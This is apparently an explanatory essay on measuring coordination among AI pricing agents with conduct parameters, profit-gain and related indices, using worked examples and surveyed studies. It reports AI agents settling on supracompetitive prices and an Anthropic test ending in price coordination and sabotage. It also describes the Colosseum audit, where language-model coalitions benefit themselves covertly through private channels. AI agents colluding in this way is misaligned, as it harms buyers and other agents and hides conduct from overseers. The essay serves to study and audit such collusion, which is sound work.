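# Measuring coordination among AI agents with conduct parameters

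## What a conduct parameter measures

A conduct parameter, usually written θ (theta), is a number that summarises how competitively the sellers in a market behave. It runs from 0, where sellers charge no more than it costs to produce one more unit, to 1, where they charge the price that maximises their combined profit. Economists have estimated it since about 1980, in markets ranging from a nineteenth-century railway cartel to California's wholesale electricity exchange, mostly to learn whether firms that ought to be competing were keeping prices up.

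The same question now arises with AI agents. Suppose several agents set prices for rival sellers, prices settle well above cost, and an evaluator has to say how coordinated the agents are. The evaluator can use θ to express the degree of coordination as a number. Economists have argued about θ for decades, so its weaknesses are unusually well known.

A reinforcement learner tries actions, records what they earn and shifts towards the ones that earn more. Most of this research uses Q-learning, in which the program keeps a running estimate of the long-run payoff of each price it could charge in each situation. Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello showed in 2020 that Q-learners in a simulated two-seller market arrive at high prices using only their own payoff history, as *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) recounts. However, *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds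 little evidence that real sellers use Q-learning.

The other kind of agent runs on a language model, which reads a description of the market and its past prices and replies with a price. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that two such agents could coordinate, but that raising their number to five prevented coordination for as long as the experiments ran. Knudsen's *Testet KI-agenters «samarbeidsevner»* (2026) reported that when the AI developer Anthropic tested agents' ability to cooperate, the test ended in price coordination and sabotage.

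### The terms

Demand relates the price of a product to the quantity buyers want. The inverse demand function P(Q) gives the price at which buyers will take a total quantity Q. Its slope P′(Q) is negative because sellers must lower the price to sell more. Marginal cost (MC) is the cost of producing one more unit. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which the quantity sold falls when the price rises by one per cent.

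Under perfect competition, each seller takes the market price as given, and price equals marginal cost. A monopolist, as the only seller, restricts output to raise the price. Several sellers maximising their combined profit would also choose the monopoly price. Most markets of interest have a handful of sellers and lie between these extremes. Economists have two standard models for them. In Cournot's 1838 model, sellers choose quantities simultaneously, each taking the others' quantities as fixed. Bertrand's 1883 model is the same except that sellers choose prices. The outcome of either model is a Nash equilibrium, in which no seller could do better by changing only its own choice.

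Both models describe a single round. In a repeated game, the same sellers meet many times and can respond to what happened in earlier rounds. This can support high prices, because a seller that undercuts the others today may face low prices for many rounds afterwards. RBB Economics' *Conjectural Variations and Competition Policy* (2011), a review for Britain's Office of Fair Trading, gives the standard result that repetition can sustain any price between the one-round price and the monopoly price if sellers care enough about future profits.

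Collusion is explicit when sellers communicate to agree on a price, and tacit when only the expectation of punishment keeps the price up, without any agreement. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) points out that tacit coordination without communication is generally lawful, because illegal collusion requires an agreement. According to *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024), many economists call a high price collusive only if threats sustain it. Collusion is therefore a narrower category than high pricing, and *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) urges regulators to distinguish the two. Here, a supracompetitive price is any price above the one-round Nash outcome, whatever its cause.

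### From one seller's decision to θ

Take N identical sellers of the same product. Seller i produces qᵢ, and total output is Q. If the seller produces one more unit, it gains the price of that unit. It also loses a little on every unit it was already selling, because extra output pushes the price down. How far the price falls depends on what happens to total output, and so on what the rivals do. Let v stand for the change in the rivals' combined output that seller i expects for each unit it adds. Total output then changes by 1 + v, and the quantity that maximises the seller's profit satisfies

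P + qᵢP′(Q)(1 + v) = MC.

Identical sellers produce equal shares, so qᵢ = Q/N. Substituting this, and writing θ for (1 + v)/N, gives the equation on which the whole method rests:

P + θQP′(Q) = MC.

*The Oligopoly Solution Concept Is Identified* (Bresnahan, 1982) calls the left-hand side perceived marginal revenue, which is the amount that sellers' behaviour implies they think one more unit adds to revenue. When θ = 0, the second term is zero and price equals marginal cost. When θ = 1, sellers take full account of how much extra output lowers the price everyone receives, as a monopolist would. Cournot sellers expect no reaction from rivals, so v = 0 and θ = 1/N, and each seller considers the effect of the lower price only on its own share of sales.

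Moving from one seller to the market requires the sellers' individual conditions to add up to a condition on totals. Matsumura and Otani (2026) note in *Revisiting the Identification of the Conduct Parameter in Homogeneous Goods Markets* that these conditions do add up for Cournot when marginal cost is constant or linear. Genesove and Mullin (1998) observe in *Testing static oligopoly models* that θ = 1/N still describes Cournot when sellers' costs differ a little, provided that MC is the simple average of their marginal costs.

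Rearranging the equation shows what θ measures. Move MC to the left, divide by P, and use the fact that the elasticity of demand, ε, equals −P/(QP′(Q)). The result is

θ = ε × (P − MC)/P.

The conduct parameter θ is the elasticity-adjusted Lerner index, which is the margin over marginal cost as a share of the price, multiplied by the elasticity of demand. The adjustment is needed because the most profitable margin depends on how readily buyers leave. A monopolist facing an elasticity of 5 does best with a margin of 20 per cent, while one facing an elasticity of 2 does best with 50 per cent. Both are fully exploiting their position, so θ is 1 for both.

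### A market with two sellers

For example, two sellers offer the same product, inverse demand is P = 100 − Q, and each seller has a marginal cost of 10 and no fixed costs. The slope P′(Q) is −1, so the equation becomes 100 − Q − θQ = 10, which gives Q = 90/(1 + θ). Anyone who sees the price can calculate θ as (P − 10)/(100 − P).

| Outcome | θ | Price | Total output | Joint profit | Lerner index | Elasticity |
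|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect competition | 0 | 10 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Cournot | 0.5 | 40 | 60 | 1,800 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Joint profit maximisation | 1 | 55 | 45 | 2,025 | 0.82 | 1.22 |

In the Cournot row, a seller that expects its rival to produce 30 units earns q(60 − q) by producing q units. This profit is highest when q is 30, so neither seller can earn more by changing only its own output. The price is 40.

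If two AI agents run this market and settle at a price of 46, they sell 54 units between them, and θ is 36/54, or about 0.67. That is a third of the way from Cournot to joint profit maximisation on the θ scale. RBB Economics advises caution with such in-between values because they correspond to no well-defined model of behaviour. Its own scale is N times larger, so Cournot sits at 1. A θ above zero is not evidence of collusion, since the Cournot sellers in the table charge four times their marginal cost without coordinating.

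How strongly a given θ suggests coordination also depends on whether the agents set prices or quantities. Two agents setting quantities would produce a θ of 0.5 just by competing in a single round. If they set prices instead, each could take the whole market by charging slightly less than the other, so Bertrand's model predicts a price of 10, and a θ of 0.5 would be well above the level expected from one round of competition.

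### Beliefs about rivals

The derivation started from v, the reaction that a seller expects from its rivals, and one can read θ literally as a measure of that belief. In 1924 Bowley introduced the idea that a seller anticipates its rivals' reactions, which Frisch later named "conjectural variation." Rasmusen (1999), in *Conjectural Variation*, illustrates the idea with Britain as a small oil producer facing the OPEC cartel. If Britain's conjecture is −1, it expects OPEC to cut output by a barrel for every barrel Britain adds. At 0 it expects OPEC to keep its output unchanged, at 1 to add a barrel as well, and at 10 to add ten barrels.

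In the two-seller market, the conjecture v equals 2θ − 1, so it is one third for the agents at a price of 46. Each behaves as though withholding three units would lead the other to withhold one. This has problems as a description of what goes on inside a seller.

The model has one round and the sellers move simultaneously, so no seller can react to another's choice. A seller that expects its rival's output to depend on its own is expecting the rival to respond to a choice the rival has not seen. Rasmusen remarks that this belief comes from outside the model and that zero is the only conjecture that leaves neither player mistaken.

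The conjecture usually gets sellers' reactions wrong, even if the single round is treated as shorthand for a longer game in which reactions do occur. RBB Economics consider two sellers who share the monopoly profit because each knows that the other would punish cheating by returning to competitive output permanently. In the example market, with Cournot output as the punishment, each seller produces 22.5 units. This fits a conjecture of v = 1, meaning that the rival matches any increase unit for unit. In fact, a seller that cheated would do best to jump to 33.75 units, and its rival would still produce 22.5 in that round. In the next round both would produce 30, so the rival would raise its output while the cheating seller lowered its own. In 1949 the economist William Fellner described such sellers as "right for the wrong reasons". Here the conjecture gives the correct price but describes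 a reaction that would never happen.

In 1981 Bresnahan tried to repair the theory by allowing only consistent conjectures, which match how the rival would want to respond near the equilibrium. This does little to explain high prices. In the example market, a seller with conjecture v wants to produce (90 − the rival's output)/(2 + v), so it cuts its output by 1/(2 + v) for each unit the rival adds. A conjecture is consistent if v = −1/(2 + v), and the only solution is v = −1, which gives a price of 10. The Cournot conjecture of zero is inconsistent because a Cournot seller would want to cut its output by half a unit for each unit the rival adds. Matsumura and Otani point out that in other markets a consistent equilibrium may not exist or may not be unique.

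Other economists derived conjectures from explicitly dynamic models, but their results conflict. RBB Economics review two of these models. Dockner's 1992 model, in which firms pay to adjust their output, supports only conjectures of zero or below, and therefore outcomes at least as competitive as Cournot. Cabral's 1995 model produces collusive conjectures, but only for two sellers with linear demand and a particular kind of punishment. Its values are also odd. If the sellers give next period's profit half the weight of today's, the matching conjecture is 2.7. These results give an evaluator no grounds for inferring what a seller expects from an estimated θ.

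### θ as a summary of the price

Most economists who use θ no longer claim that it measures sellers' beliefs. They use it to describe the outcome, meaning that sellers price as if they held the corresponding conjecture, whatever they actually believe. Kim and Knittel (2004), in *Biases in Static Oligopoly Models?*, call this the "as-if" conduct parameter and define it as the elasticity-adjusted Lerner index. Defenders of this approach argue that repeated games can support a range of outcomes as Nash equilibria, so a one-round equation with a free parameter can stand in for an unmodelled dynamic game.

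The as-if reading is the natural one for AI agents. A basic Q-learner stores a table of estimates of what its own prices will earn, and nothing in the table has to correspond to v. A language model may well write about how it expects rivals to respond, but computing θ from prices does not test whether that text is accurate.

Under this reading, θ can also be an average over very different behaviour. Genesove and Mullin imagine an industry that alternates between perfect competition and perfect collusion. Its average θ of 0.5 is a fair measure of its market power over time, but a poor guide to any single period. Two Cournot sellers also have a θ of 0.5, but in the example market their price would be 40, while the alternating industry's price would switch between 10 and 55. An evaluator who reports only the average would miss these swings, which may be the most informative part of the record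 for AI agents.

Once θ is no longer interpreted as a measure of beliefs, it does not identify the cause of a high margin. RBB Economics note that, in general, fixed costs, better products and lower production costs can all put price above marginal cost, and measuring the gap does not show which of them did. The problem is acute with learning agents. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) reproduced the high prices of Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners, but the usual explanation, that each agent deters the other from undercutting, failed its tests. The value of θ would be the same whether or not deterrence caused the high prices.

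### Why anyone estimates it

θ is a margin multiplied by an elasticity, but estimating it takes a statistical method because the margin depends on marginal cost, which is rarely visible from outside a firm. Accounts record spending by category and period, which is seldom the cost of one more unit. Policy-makers have often used measures of concentration instead, such as the market shares of the largest firms. Kim and Knittel warn that these may be only weakly related to margins, and cite work on restructured electricity markets in which the relation could even be negative.

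Bresnahan's paper argued that movements in price and quantity can reveal θ without any data on cost or profit, provided that demand shifts in the right way. Whether an evaluator of AI agents needs such a method depends on the setting. In a simulation, the evaluator wrote the demand function and chose the marginal cost, so they can compute θ with a line of arithmetic, as in the example above. When the agents price real goods for real firms, the evaluator, like an economist studying any other industry, can see prices and perhaps quantities but not costs.

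## The choice of scale and benchmark

An evaluator who knows a simulated market's demand and costs still has to decide what to report. In the example market, two agents settle at a price of 46 and sell 54 units between them. Their θ is 0.67, but other common indices give 0.64, 0.40 or 0.33 for the same outcome. If the evaluator also changes the definition of competition, the 0.64 and 0.40 become 0.96 and 0.80. All of these figures are correct, but they measure different things. Papers on AI agents switch between these measures, sometimes using the same symbol for different ones.

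### Five indices for one outcome

Several of the indices place the outcome between two reference points. The floor is the static Nash benchmark, the outcome when each agent best responds to the others in a single round. The ceiling is the joint-profit benchmark, the outcome that maximises the agents' total profit. If the agents in the example market set quantities, the floor is a price of 40 with a joint profit of 1,800, and the ceiling is a price of 55 with a joint profit of 2,025.

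Research on pricing agents most often uses the profit-gain index, Δ (delta). Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) defined it in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* as observed profit minus Nash profit, divided by monopoly profit minus Nash profit. At a price of 46, the agents earn a margin of 36 on 54 units, for a profit of 1,944. Δ is therefore 144/225, or 0.64, so they have captured 64 per cent of the extra profit that coordination could bring. The price-gain index is the same ratio with prices in place of profits. The price is 6 above the Cournot price, out of a possible 15, so this index is 0.40.

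The profit figure is higher because profit flattens out as it nears its maximum. In the example market, joint profit equals 2,025 − (55 − P)², so Δ = 1 − (1 − g)², where g is the price-gain index. Agents who raise the price halfway from the floor to the monopoly level collect three quarters of the extra profit. A small price change therefore moves Δ a lot near the floor and very little near the monopoly level.

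The formula changes with the shape of demand. Most simulations use logit demand, in which buyers split smoothly among somewhat different products and the option of buying nothing. *Market Signal Injection* (2026) derives the slope of Δ at the Nash price for this case. It shows that if two sellers both cut their price by 0.01, Δ falls by about 0.037, and with three sellers it falls by about 0.024.

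That paper uses Δ for profits, but *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) uses the same symbol for the price-gain index. In the example market, a price gain of 0.60 corresponds to a profit gain of 0.84, so anyone comparing two papers has to check which ratio each one reports.

The third alternative is the profit weight, κ (kappa). Suppose each seller maximises its own profit plus κ times the profit of every rival. A seller that adds a unit now counts the fall in price on its own sales in full and the fall on its rivals' sales at a rate of κ. With N identical sellers, each producing Q/N, the best choice satisfies

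P + (Q/N)(1 + (N − 1)κ)P′(Q) = MC.

Comparing this with the equation for θ gives

θ = (1 + (N − 1)κ)/N.

With two sellers κ = 2θ − 1, so the agents at a price of 46 have a κ of 0.33. Each behaves as though a dollar of its rival's profit were worth 33 cents of its own. For two sellers κ also equals the conjecture v, so the evaluator can explain the same price by expected reactions or by concern for the rival's profit, and the data fit both equally well. Rearranging the formula shows that κ is θ rescaled to equal zero at Cournot: κ = (θ − 1/N)/(1 − 1/N).

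Finally, the evaluator can report that the price is 15 per cent above the Cournot price. This percentage can be calculated without a ceiling, and it is the easiest figure to explain to buyers. It does not show how far the agents could have raised the price. The monopoly price in this market is 37.5 per cent above the Cournot price, but in another market it might be only 15 per cent above.

| Index | Calculation at P = 46 | Value | Question it answers |
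|---|---|---|---|
| θ | 36/54 | 0.67 | How large is the margin, given how readily buyers leave? |
| Profit gain, Δ | (1,944 − 1,800)/(2,025 − 1,800) | 0.64 | What share of the extra profit from coordinating did the agents get? |
| Price gain | (46 − 40)/(55 − 40) | 0.40 | How far has the price moved towards the monopoly price? |
| Profit weight, κ | 2 × 0.67 − 1 | 0.33 | How much concern for the rival's profit would explain the price? |
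| Percentage elevation | 46/40 − 1 | 15% | How much more do buyers pay than under Cournot? |
| Profit gain from marginal cost | 1,944/2,025 | 0.96 | What share of the monopoly profit did the agents get? |
| Price gain from marginal cost | (46 − 10)/(55 − 10) | 0.80 | What share of the monopoly margin did they charge? |

Δ also does not show how much money is at stake. With two Cournot sellers and linear demand, a rise in Δ from 0 to 1 means a 12.5 per cent rise in profit, so agents with a Δ of 0.64 earn 8 per cent more than Cournot sellers. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) calculate in *Artificial Collusion* that the same rise in Δ means a 51 per cent rise in profit in the two-seller logit market of Calvano and colleagues. No index in the table measures the harm to buyers. At a price of 46, buyers lose 342 relative to Cournot, counting both the higher price and the purchases they give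 up, while the sellers gain only 144.

### The number of sellers

Two Cournot sellers have a θ of 0.5 without any coordination, so their κ is zero. Five Cournot sellers would have a θ of 0.2, so if five agents have a θ of 0.5, something is keeping the price above the Cournot level. Their κ is 0.375.

In the example market the price is 40 in both cases. Two Cournot sellers would charge 40, but five would charge 25, so the five agents are pricing 60 per cent above that price. Their price gain is 0.50 and their Δ is 0.75. An evaluator should therefore not use θ alone to compare groups of different sizes. θ still measures how far the market is from perfect competition, which may matter more to a buyer than whether the sellers coordinated.

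### Prices or quantities

The Cournot floor is right only if the agents choose quantities. If they choose prices for identical products, the floor is the Bertrand price of 10, and the last two rows of the table apply. An evaluator would then call the same outcome almost perfect coordination.

κ breaks down altogether in this second game. Two sellers who share the market at a price above cost each get half the joint profit, and a seller with weight κ values this at (1 + κ)/2 of the total. By undercutting, it gets the total. Undercutting is better for any κ below 1, so no intermediate weight can account for a price of 46, and the value of 0.33 has a meaning only for quantity-setters.

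When products differ somewhat, a seller that prices slightly above its rival no longer loses all its customers, which is one reason why simulations use logit demand. Calvano and colleagues' baseline has two sellers, a marginal cost of 1, a Nash price of 1.473 and a monopoly price of 1.925. Marginal cost would be a poor zero point for a profit index here, because each seller earns 0.2229 at the Nash price and 0.3375 at the monopoly price, so sellers who were only competing would score 0.66.

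θ behaves differently in this market too. Few buyers give up on both products when both prices rise, so the market-wide elasticity is low, and multiplying it by the margin gives a θ of only 0.11 at the Nash price. Two sellers who are not coordinating therefore have a θ of 0.5, 0 or 0.11, depending on the game. At a price of 1.70, halfway to monopoly, θ is 0.37, κ is 0.48 and Δ is 0.71.

One formula can have several meanings within a single paper. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) applies the profit-gain index to both a logit pricing game and a Cournot game. This is legitimate because each game has its own floor and ceiling, but equal index values in the two games do not imply equal price rises or equal losses to buyers.

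### Price grids and several equilibria

Q-learning requires a finite list of actions, so researchers replace the continuous range of prices with a grid, which may not include the exact Nash price. On Calvano and colleagues' grid of fifteen prices, Δ is −0.02 if both agents choose the price just below Nash and 0.12 if both choose the price just above. A Δ of 0.12 may therefore come from agents that are competing as hard as the grid allows. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) marks on its charts the value that results from the grid alone, so readers can see how much the grid does not explain.

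Δ also depends on where the grid begins and ends. Calvano and colleagues' grid runs from slightly below the Nash price to slightly above the monopoly price, so most of its prices are above Nash. Two agents picking from it at random would have an average Δ of about 0.5. On a fifteen-step Cournot grid running exactly from the Nash quantity to the monopoly quantity, random choices would score about 0.7. A study that reports Δ should therefore also report the score of random play, since agents that have learned nothing can score 0.5.

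A grid can also create several Nash equilibria. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) analyses a market with identical products, a marginal cost of 2 and a hundred possible prices. Both 2.0282 and 2.1291 are Nash prices, and the margin at the higher price is more than four times the margin at the lower. If the evaluator uses the lower price as the floor, agents charging the higher price appear to coordinate slightly, although neither could gain by changing its price on its own.

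*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists three equilibria for a Cournot game with whole-number quantities, in which the two sellers produce 3 and 3, 2 and 4, or 4 and 2. Total output is 6 in each, so indices based on price or joint profit have the same value in all three. But the survey scores algorithms by their average distance from 3, so a pair producing 2 and 4 is scored as one unit away from equilibrium even though it is in equilibrium.

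Choosing a floor is much harder when agents commit to rules instead of prices. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), each player chooses a complete pricing rule before the first round, for example one that matches the rival's last price. This choice of rules is a one-round game with a symmetric Nash equilibrium at every price level from 2 to 10, so "the Nash outcome" does not identify a floor. The study uses a price of 2 because the players can sustain it with rules that ignore the rival, whereas any higher price needs a rule that deters undercutting. This choice is sensible, but it depends on a judgement about what counts as competition.

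θ would not help in this market. Buyers purchase one unit whatever the price, so the elasticity is zero at every price short of the limit, and a margin multiplied by zero is zero. The price-gain and profit-gain indices both work and, because sales never fall, give the same number.

### Sellers with different costs

The ceiling has caused no difficulty so far because identical sellers can divide the monopoly profit equally. Suppose instead that one agent in the example market has a marginal cost of 10 and the other a marginal cost of 20. As Cournot competitors, they charge 43.33 and earn 1,111 and 544, or 1,656 together. Joint profit is highest when the lower-cost seller produces everything, in which case it earns 2,025 and the other earns nothing.

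The higher-cost seller would accept this only in return for a payment of at least 544. Human cartels have sometimes arranged such payments, but agents that can only post prices or quantities cannot. If outputs stay constant from round to round and each seller must earn at least its Cournot profit, their highest possible joint profit is about 1,874, so perfectly coordinated agents would have a Δ of 0.59 rather than 1. The evaluator can keep the ceiling at 2,025 to measure how close the agents come to acting as one firm, or lower it to 1,874 to measure how well they coordinate with the means they have.

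When Calvano and colleagues gave their Q-learners different costs, Δ fell as the cost gap widened, and the less efficient seller took a disproportionate share of the gain. They attribute part of the fall to the absence of side payments, and conclude that the agents had settled on a division that did not maximise total profit, which is different from failing to coordinate.

Unequal costs also make the floor for θ depend on how the evaluator averages costs. Cournot corresponds to 1/N under a simple average, but Genesove and Mullin note that it corresponds to the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares, when costs are weighted by market share. In this example, weighting raises the floor from 0.50 to 0.52, and the gap grows as the shares become less equal.

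The ceiling also depends on how patient the agents are. Calvano and colleagues accept monopoly profit as the reference point only when agents value the future enough for monopoly pricing to be an equilibrium of the repeated game. In their baseline, if sellers punished undercutting by competing for ever after, they would have to value profit in the next period at least about 40 per cent as much as profit today to sustain monopoly pricing. This threshold is only theoretical, because their Q-learners never punished in this way.

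### Capacity limits and things that carry over

Suppose the identical sellers with costs of 10 set prices, but each has only 27 units to sell. At a price of 46 both sell out. Neither gains by changing its price, since it has no more units to sell at a lower price and would lose too many buyers at a higher one. The Nash price is now 46, and the agents who looked almost perfectly coordinated in the last two rows of the table are not coordinating at all. An evaluator who enters a marginal cost of 10 still gets a θ of 0.67.

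Capacity limits can affect the Nash price even when sellers can together supply more than the market demands. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses marginal cost as the Nash price for sellers with limited capacity, provided each can supply more than half the market. That would be wrong in the example market. If each seller can produce 60 units and one charges the marginal cost of 10, it sells out and leaves some buyers unserved. The other can charge those buyers 25 and earn at least 225, so a price of 10 for both is not an equilibrium.

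Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi (2024), in *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets*, recomputed both benchmarks for a market of this kind. Their agents resemble two airlines selling a fixed stock of seats before departure, and face the same demand and costs as Calvano and colleagues' sellers. No formula gives the equilibrium, so the researchers treated the whole selling season as one game in which each agent chooses all its prices in advance, and solved that game numerically.

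Friedrich and colleagues limit seat capacity to 440 sales per period, on a scale where monopoly sales are 365. This limit raises the Nash price from 1.473 to 1.693 and leaves the monopoly price at 1.925. If they had kept 1.473 as the floor of the index, agents that were merely competing would have had a price gain of 0.49. As capacity falls towards 365, the Nash price rises until it equals the monopoly price, where the index is undefined because its denominator, the difference between the two prices, is zero. They chose their capacity to keep the two prices apart.

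An unsold seat is a state variable, something that carries over from one round to the next and affects what agents can earn. State variables can give agents a reason other than coordination to depart from the one-round Nash price. Suppose the quantity-setting agents in the example market can hold back a unit today and sell it tomorrow, and that this option is worth 9. The real cost of selling a unit today is then 19. The Cournot price at that cost is 46, and θ calculated with that cost is 0.5. An evaluator who instead used the one-round Nash price of 40 as the benchmark would mistake the agents' planning for coordination.

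Economists who study such markets usually replace the one-round benchmark with a Markov perfect equilibrium. As *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) explains, each seller's strategy in this equilibrium depends only on the state variables that currently affect profits, and each seller maximizes its profit over time given the others' strategies. Sellers therefore don't respond to old prices that no longer affect anyone's profit, which rules out most ways of punishing a rival for past undercutting.

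Past prices sometimes remain part of the state. *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (Klein, 2018) studies sellers who take turns changing their prices. When one seller moves, the rival's last price is still in force and so affects profit. Klein's agents could collude by responding to that price alone. The floor in such a game has to be a competitive Markov perfect equilibrium, and the evaluator must choose which one, as on a price grid.

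### Agents that do not know demand

The benchmarks so far assume that agents know how buyers respond to prices. Real agents have to estimate this, and they commonly simplify the estimate by leaving out rivals. Suppose that each of two sellers has no costs and sells 10 − 2p + r units, where p is its own price and r is its rival's. The Nash price is 3.33 and the monopoly price is 5. Each agent ignores r and estimates from past data how its sales vary with p. If r tended to rise by half as much as p in those data, the agent estimates that it loses only 1.5 sales when it raises its price by 1, instead of 2, because the rival's higher price led some buyers to switch to it. It therefore charges too much, and both agents settle at a price of 4.

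Their price gain is 0.40 and their Δ is 0.64, the same as for the agents at 46, even though neither agent has considered the other. *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (2026) describes how this can happen more generally. When sellers' price experiments move together and their estimates omit rivals' prices, the market can drift from Nash to an equilibrium in which sellers behave as if they expected rivals to react. A conjecture that economists once took to be a belief can therefore arise from a statistical error.

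*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) keeps the floor at the Nash price under the true demand function. With that floor, the index measures how much more the agents charge than well-informed competitors would, which is the right measure for a study of harm. To detect coordination beyond the effect of the agents' flawed method, an evaluator would need a floor of 4, the price at which two agents using that method settle without trying to coordinate.

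The position paper *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) overlooks the distinction. It claims that sellers can earn more than the Nash profit only by colluding, and therefore treats Δ as a measure of collusion. But the agents at 4 earn more than the Nash profit without colluding, and so can sellers with too little capacity to undercut one another.

### Values outside the scale

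The indices can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, and they do so at different points. If the agents in the example market raise their price to 70, they sell 30 units and earn 1,800, the same profit as at the Cournot price of 40. The profit index Δ is therefore 0, but the price gain is 2, θ is 2 and κ is 3. Δ has the same value as it would under Cournot competition, even though the agents charge more than a monopolist would.

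*Who Leads and Who Collects* found this pattern in a market with four language-model agents, all copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 nano. The average price was 2.62, against a monopoly price of 2.05, so the price gain was 1.78, but Δ was −0.15. The study therefore also sorts runs into categories, including separate ones for prices far above monopoly and prices below cost, because a low Δ alone would make both look like competition.

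The indices also diverge below the Nash price. At a price of 30, the agents in the example market have a price gain of −0.67 and a Δ of −1.78. Their κ is −0.43, as if each agent were willing to give up some profit to reduce its rival's. Their θ is still positive, at 0.29, because it turns negative only when price falls below marginal cost. Researchers sometimes cut off values outside the range before averaging, which makes charts tidier but removes evidence that agents are overshooting or waging a price war.

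### Averages over sellers, periods and runs

An index for a market with several agents has to combine their results. Friedrich and colleagues give three pairs of individual profit gains with the same average: 0.1 and 0.1, 0 and 0.2, and −0.1 and 0.3. In the first pair, both agents gain a little. In the last, one exploits the other. Their index is a generalised mean, which takes the square root of each gain's size, keeps its sign, averages the roots and squares the result, again keeping the sign. The three pairs score 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01, so an agent that gains at its partner's expense lowers the score. They acknowledge that the choice is subjective.

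*How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) bases its index on the profit of the worst-off seller, so the index is positive only if every seller earns more than the lowest Nash profit. This suits a theory in which every participant must benefit from colluding, but it is less suitable for measuring harm to buyers, because prices can be high even when one seller gains nothing.

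Genesove and Mullin's alternating industry, with its average θ of 0.5, shows how the measures can differ when averaged over time. In the example market, its average joint profit is 1,012.5, which gives a Δ of −3.5 measured from the Cournot floor. Its average price is 32.5, which gives a price gain of −0.5. θ itself depends on when the averaging is done. Calculating θ from the average price and quantity gives 0.33 instead of 0.5.

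The same happens with repeated runs of an experiment, where it can matter more for assessing AI agents. Suppose that half the runs end at the Cournot price of 40 and half at the monopoly price of 55. The average Δ is 0.50, but the average price of 47.5 corresponds to a Δ of 0.75, and no run ended at either Δ. A regulator would want to know that the agents either compete or collude fully, because the obvious thing to study is what causes them to switch from one to the other.

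Real results can be almost as divided. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, four copies of Google's Gemini had a mean Δ of 0.72 and a median of 0.87 over twenty runs. Sixteen runs were close to monopoly profit, and the other four got stuck at a price of 3.00, where the sellers earned less than half the Nash profit. Results for deep reinforcement learners, which use neural networks instead of a table, also vary widely. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), Δ averaged about 0.30 but ranged from 0.10 to 0.60 over a hundred runs that differed only in their random seeds.

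More rounds do not make up for too few runs. *Who Leads and Who Collects* found that Δ in one stretch of fifty rounds was very similar to Δ in another stretch of the same run, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.99. Twenty long runs are therefore closer to twenty observations than to thousands, and the study shows each run as a separate point.

### Tasks without prices

The profit-gain index needs only payoffs, so an evaluator can use it where nobody sets a price for buyers. The index is then the agents' gain in total payoff over the Nash equilibrium, divided by the largest gain they could achieve. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) takes this approach to auctions. It defines collusion as payoffs above those of the strict Nash equilibrium, where any player would do worse by changing its action alone.

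For example, two agents bid whole-dollar amounts below 10 for an item worth 10 to each. The higher bidder wins and pays its bid, and a coin toss settles ties. In the only strict Nash equilibrium, both bid 9 and share a gain of 1. If both bid 0, they share 10. If both bid 4, they share 6, and their index is (6 − 1)/(10 − 1) = 5/9, or 0.56. Because the agents are buyers, a low price indicates collusion.

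Without a demand curve, there is no elasticity, so θ is undefined. In a market, an evaluator can also learn something about margins from shifts in demand, even if costs are hidden. In an arbitrary task, the evaluator must know the payoff function to infer conduct at all.

Adding payoffs together is also a problem. Firms' profits are all in money, but a designer chooses how many points each AI agent gets for a task. Suppose two agents each earn 2 points in the Nash equilibrium and 3 in the observed outcome, and would earn 5 and 3 in the best joint outcome. The index is 0.50. If the designer doubles the second agent's points, the index rises to 0.60, although neither agent has acted differently.

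In many tasks, the designer wants the AI agents to cooperate, and a high joint payoff is a success. Collusion then means that some agents work together against the rest or against the task. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for auditing this kind of collusion. Language-model agents schedule meetings, allocate software jobs or transfer hospital patients. Each agent controls some of the decisions, and the researchers know the reward for every combination of decisions, so they can calculate what the reward would have been if an agent had chosen differently.

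Their first measure, overall regret, is the group's shortfall from the best joint reward, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. It resembles one minus a profit-gain index, except that a value of 1 corresponds to a low reward that depends on the task, not to the Nash outcome. It therefore does not show whether the agents did better than they would have if each had acted in its own interest.

The second measure is based on each agent's regret, which is the extra reward the agent could have obtained by changing only its own decisions. If every agent's regret is zero, the outcome is a Nash equilibrium. Coalition advantage is the average regret of agents outside a suspected coalition minus the average regret of those inside, and it is positive when the insiders have done better for themselves. It detects effects that a group total misses. In the hospital task, coalitions told to benefit themselves covertly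 usually had a positive coalition advantage, but overall regret stayed at its normal level if they included the agent that controlled shared resources.

Nakamura and colleagues also use a weight, λ (lambda), which runs from 0 for an agent pursuing only the group's objective to 1 for an agent pursuing only the coalition's. λ resembles κ, but the researchers set it roughly through the instructions they give instead of solving for it from an equilibrium condition. They then look for signs of it in actions and messages.

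In the main experiment, the researchers gave two agents a private channel without telling them to collude. Coalition advantage rose in 11 of 19 models compared with a control without the channel. This is weak evidence by itself, because chance would raise the measure in about half the models. Another language model scored the messages for collusion from 0 to 5, and its score rose by a point or more for only 2 of the 19. When the researchers told the pair to maximise their combined reward, each measure rose in 15 models.

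Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having more room to communicate. Their measures also require the auditor to know who belongs to the coalition. In a market, the auditor can start from the list of sellers, but in a team of cooperating agents, finding the coalition may be the hardest part of the audit.

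## When prices and quantities reveal conduct

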